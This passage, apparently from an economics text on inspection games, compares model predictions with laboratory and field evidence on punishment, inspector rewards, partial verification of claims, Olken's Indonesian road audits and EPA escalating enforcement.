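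About half of the participants played 15 periods with low punishment and then 15 with high punishment, and the others played them in the opposite order. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the 15 period averages.

| | Predicted | Observed, low punishment first | Observed, high punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |
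| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |

Harsher punishment reduced inspections, but by far less than the 63 percentage points the model predicts. It also reduced theft, contrary to the model's prediction.

People tended to make the choice with the higher average payoff, but many did not. Among those who started with low punishment, inspectors checked about 52 per cent of the time while punishment was low. Stealing then earned 5 − 0.52 × 6 = 1.9 points on average, yet only about 60 per cent of inspectees stole. Under high punishment, stealing lost about 4 points on average, yet 40 per cent of inspectees still stole. Inspectors had less at stake, since checking gained them about 1 point under low punishment and lost them about 1 under high. This may be why Rauhut and Junker found that punishment affected theft more strongly than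 inspection.

Rauhut also compared the choices with a learning model in which players expect others to keep behaving as they have on average so far. The comparison showed that people learn slowly in this game, and they had only 15 periods to adjust to each level of punishment.

### Paying inspectors more and rewarding good behaviour

In 2015, Rauhut changed the inspectors' reward instead of the thieves' punishment, with 200 new participants. The model predicts that a higher reward reduces theft and leaves inspections unchanged. Theft fell, but inspections rose. Rauhut calls the rise in inspections an "own incentive effect", because people reacted to their own payoffs as well as to their opponents'. The two sides chose at the same time, so the result does not test Andreozzi's prediction that paying inspectors more increases violations if they commit first.

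Bonuses for good behaviour are a sharper test of the model. Suppose the restaurant pays its supplier 10 whenever a test finds good oil. Testing a good case then costs 20 instead of 10, so cheating must be more common for testing to be worthwhile. The break-even cheating rate rises from 10 per cent to (10 + 10)/(100 + 10), or about 18 per cent. According to the model, a reward for honesty therefore increases cheating, whereas a fine that the restaurant keeps reduces it.

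In *Encouraging compliance* (2014), Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen tested fines and bonuses. Fines deterred violations, as predicted, but bonuses had a much weaker effect on compliance than the model predicts. The difference would make sense if senders respond directly to their own incentives, because fines and bonuses both make honesty more attractive to them. A fine that the inspector keeps also encourages inspection, which reduces cheating further, while a bonus that the inspector pays discourages inspection, which works against the bonus's direct effect on the sender.

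### Choosing which part of a claim to check

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), receivers could check only one of the two numbers a sender claimed to have. The sender saw two numbers, each from 1 to 9, and could claim to have any two. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good pair or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. In one version, a pair was good if it added up to at least 11, which is true of 36 of the 81 possible pairs. Checking cost nothing, so the experiment tests which claims receivers check, not how often they check.

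Without any check, a receiver who expects every sender to claim a good pair does best to reject them all, and is right 56 per cent of the time. Looking at one number at random and accepting if it is 6 or more raises this to 75 per cent. In the receiver's best equilibrium, the receiver checks the higher claim, accepts if the claim is true and the number is at least 7, and is right 81 per cent of the time. Some senders can still lie successfully. For example, a sender holding 7 and 1 can claim 7 and 5, and the receiver will check the 7 and accept.

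Real receivers did better when they could check a number than when they could not. They checked the lower claim about a third of the time, which Burdea and colleagues compare to random auditing. They also paid more attention to whether the number matched the claim than to whether it was high. When senders chose which number to show, they almost always showed the higher one, but receivers earned about the same either way. In an earlier version of the study, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2018), the researchers had expected receivers to do better when senders chose, because the best equilibrium is simpler. Senders played close to that equilibrium, but receivers responded to them poorly.

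Senders were also more truthful than the theory predicts. In the treatment without checks, some admitted having a bad pair, although this could only hurt them. Receivers could have profited from that honesty, but they did not always act on what senders told them and earned about as much as the theory predicts.

### Announced audits of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested the effect of announced checks on 608 village road projects in Indonesia. Villages received an average of about $8,800 each to surface a dirt road, and a locally elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Olken chose some villages at random and told them, before construction began, that the government's audit agency would audit their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent. The auditors came as promised and read their findings aloud at a public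 village meeting.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten samples out of each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. The team also built four short test roads to allow for ordinary losses during building.

In villages without the announcement, 27.7 per cent of the spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method, and Olken's summary figure is 8. The reduction was no larger in villages that the auditors had already visited during construction, so the threat seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

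These villages match the game with commitment, because the audits were certain and the agency could not cancel them when theft fell. The experiment therefore shows how senders respond to checks but not how receivers respond to senders. If audits always revealed theft and anyone caught was always worse off for stealing, nobody would have stolen in the audited villages. The 19 per cent that was still missing suggests that at least one of these conditions did not hold.

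In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of them, but mostly in the paperwork, such as missing receipts or a purchase without proper bids. Findings like these rarely prove theft, and criminal prosecutions of village officials were rare. This evidence suggests that the detection probability d and the penalty F were both low. Even a check that is certain to happen may then fail to deter cheating, as with the restaurant's least reliable test. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and in their villages the audits cut the missing share of spending to an estimated 6 per cent.

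The audits also seem to have moved some of the corruption into hiring. Project officials hired more of their relatives when they expected an audit, and the auditors did not check who worked on the road. Olken treats this as suggestive, since officials may also have wanted workers they could trust.

Another part of the experiment bears on the prediction that cheating depends on the receiver's payoffs. Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the village meetings where officials account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but missing spending barely changed on average, though it did fall for wages. Olken suggests that workers had a strong reason to check whether they had been paid, while each villager bore only a small share of the loss from missing gravel. In the model's terms, the value of detection, D, was higher for a worker checking wages than for a villager checking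 gravel.

### Inspectors who look at the record

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies how the US Environmental Protection Agency treats plants according to their record. The agency divides plants covered by the Clean Air Act into those in compliance, regular violators and "high priority violators". A 2018 version of the paper describes a Texas oil refinery that entered the high priority category after a leak in 2011. The regulator doubled the refinery's fine for a further small release in 2012. The refinery left the category in 2013, after investing in pollution control.

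In quarterly data from 2007 to 2013, plants with worse status had more inspections, more violations and higher fines. This is broadly what the model predicts for a receiver whose trust depends on past behaviour. But inspectors still regularly visited plants in compliance. The EPA requires state agencies to maintain a minimum level of enforcement, so these inspectors are partly committed. Commitment can justify inspecting plants that usually obey, as it did for the restaurant when its trust was between 0.9 and 0.96.

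A plant's status is also an imperfect measure of the belief λ. More frequent inspections are likely to find more violations, so extra scrutiny can itself worsen a plant's record. Status reflects whether a plant has repaired a fault as well as what kind of owner it has. High priority violators that had not invested in the previous quarter all kept that status, while 49 per cent of those that had invested returned to compliance. These plants are more like Achim and Knoepfle's partner, whose quality can change, than a sender with a fixed type.

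Blundell and colleagues used the timing of plants' investments to estimate what fines, inspections and pollution control cost them, then simulated other policies. Without the escalating treatment, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if total fines stayed the same. Keeping the damage constant would take 519 per cent more in fines.

These figures support basing penalties on a plant's record more than they support basing inspections on it. According to the earlier version, the simulations change the fines but keep the inspection rules for each kind of plant. The simulated regulator also cannot inspect less when fines rise. That response produces the penalty paradox, so the simulations cannot show whether the paradox would occur.

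### Limited reasoning, tastes or the wrong game

Rauhut and Junker attribute their results to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated players who learned from their own experience, and added random noise to their estimates of what others would do or to their final decisions. Without noise, the simulated rates averaged out at the equilibrium and harsher punishment reduced only inspections, whereas with noise it also reduced theft. Noisy inspectors do not cut their checks enough when punishment rises, so theft stays unprofitable.

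The simulation with noisy decisions matched the laboratory results when noise and calculation had about equal weight. The simulation with noisy estimates did not match them at any level of noise. But Rauhut and Junker chose the amount of noise after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the outcome depends on the type of noise they assumed. The payoffs also made the predicted theft rate 50 per cent, the same rate that inspectees would have produced by tossing coins. A new experiment with a predicted rate of 10 or 90 per cent would be a better test.

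A shared dislike of stealing cannot by itself explain the Leipzig results. If stealing felt like losing 2 points, the inspection rate at which theft breaks even would be (5 − 2)/6, or 50 per cent, under low punishment, which is close to what inspectors did. Under high punishment it would be 3/25, or 12 per cent, but they inspected at least 31 per cent of the time. The predicted theft rate would stay at 50 per cent in both cases. Inspectors' enjoyment of catching thieves would not explain the results either, because it would push the predicted theft rate below 50 per cent even under low punishment, when the actual rate was higher.

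Tastes that vary widely between people could produce the same pattern as noise. If some people hate stealing and others enjoy it, a harsher punishment deters those who were close to indifferent, and the same applies to inspectors who differ in how much they like to check. But if tastes are the cause, the same people should keep making the same choices. Rauhut and Junker found that they often did, and the variation they report implies that a little over a quarter of the differences in people's tendency to steal or inspect came from lasting differences between them. The simulated players had no lasting differences beyond their experience, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

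The number experiment provides clearer evidence that people dislike lying. Senders could easily see that admitting to a bad pair would not help them, so those who admitted it probably cared about the truth. How many people feel this way depends on the setting. Burdea and colleagues cite studies in which about 20 per cent of people lie when the lie affects only their own payment, and others in which about 80 per cent lie to a receiver. An estimate of the share of honest types in one setting may therefore be badly wrong for another.

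Experimenters can separate a dislike of lying from poor strategic reasoning by removing the strategic inspector. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants at Paderborn University drew a number and reported it, knowing that a person or a machine might verify the report under the experiment's rules. Someone who lies less than the risk of being checked justifies may dislike lying or taking risks, but has not misjudged an opponent's strategy.

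The Leipzig participants chose at the same time and met in new random groups, so wrong timing in the model cannot explain the mismatch with their behaviour. It could easily explain a mismatch in the field. In Indonesia, villages knew that the audits would happen, and in the United States, regulators had to keep up a minimum of enforcement. In both cases, the game without commitment would wrongly predict that checks stop once they no longer cover their cost. Records of what checks find can help tell the two games apart. Without commitment, checks on a given group of partners should find enough cheating to cover their cost, while a committed receiver may go on checking at a loss.

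The Leipzig experiments did not test the belief cutoff, because the experimenters did not control inspectors' beliefs about how likely inspectees were to be honest. They could do so by using computers that never steal as a known share of the inspectees. With the same payoffs, the cutoff would be 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Under the model, if a quarter of inspectees were computers, the inspection rate should stay at 83 or 20 per cent, and the human inspectees should steal 67 per cent of the time to make up for the computers. If three quarters were computers, inspections should stop and every human should steal. But if people respond mainly to their own payoffs, as in the earlier experiments, the human inspectees would not steal more to make up for the computers. Theft would then fall as the share of computers rose, and inspections would decline gradually, starting when that share was well below 0.5.
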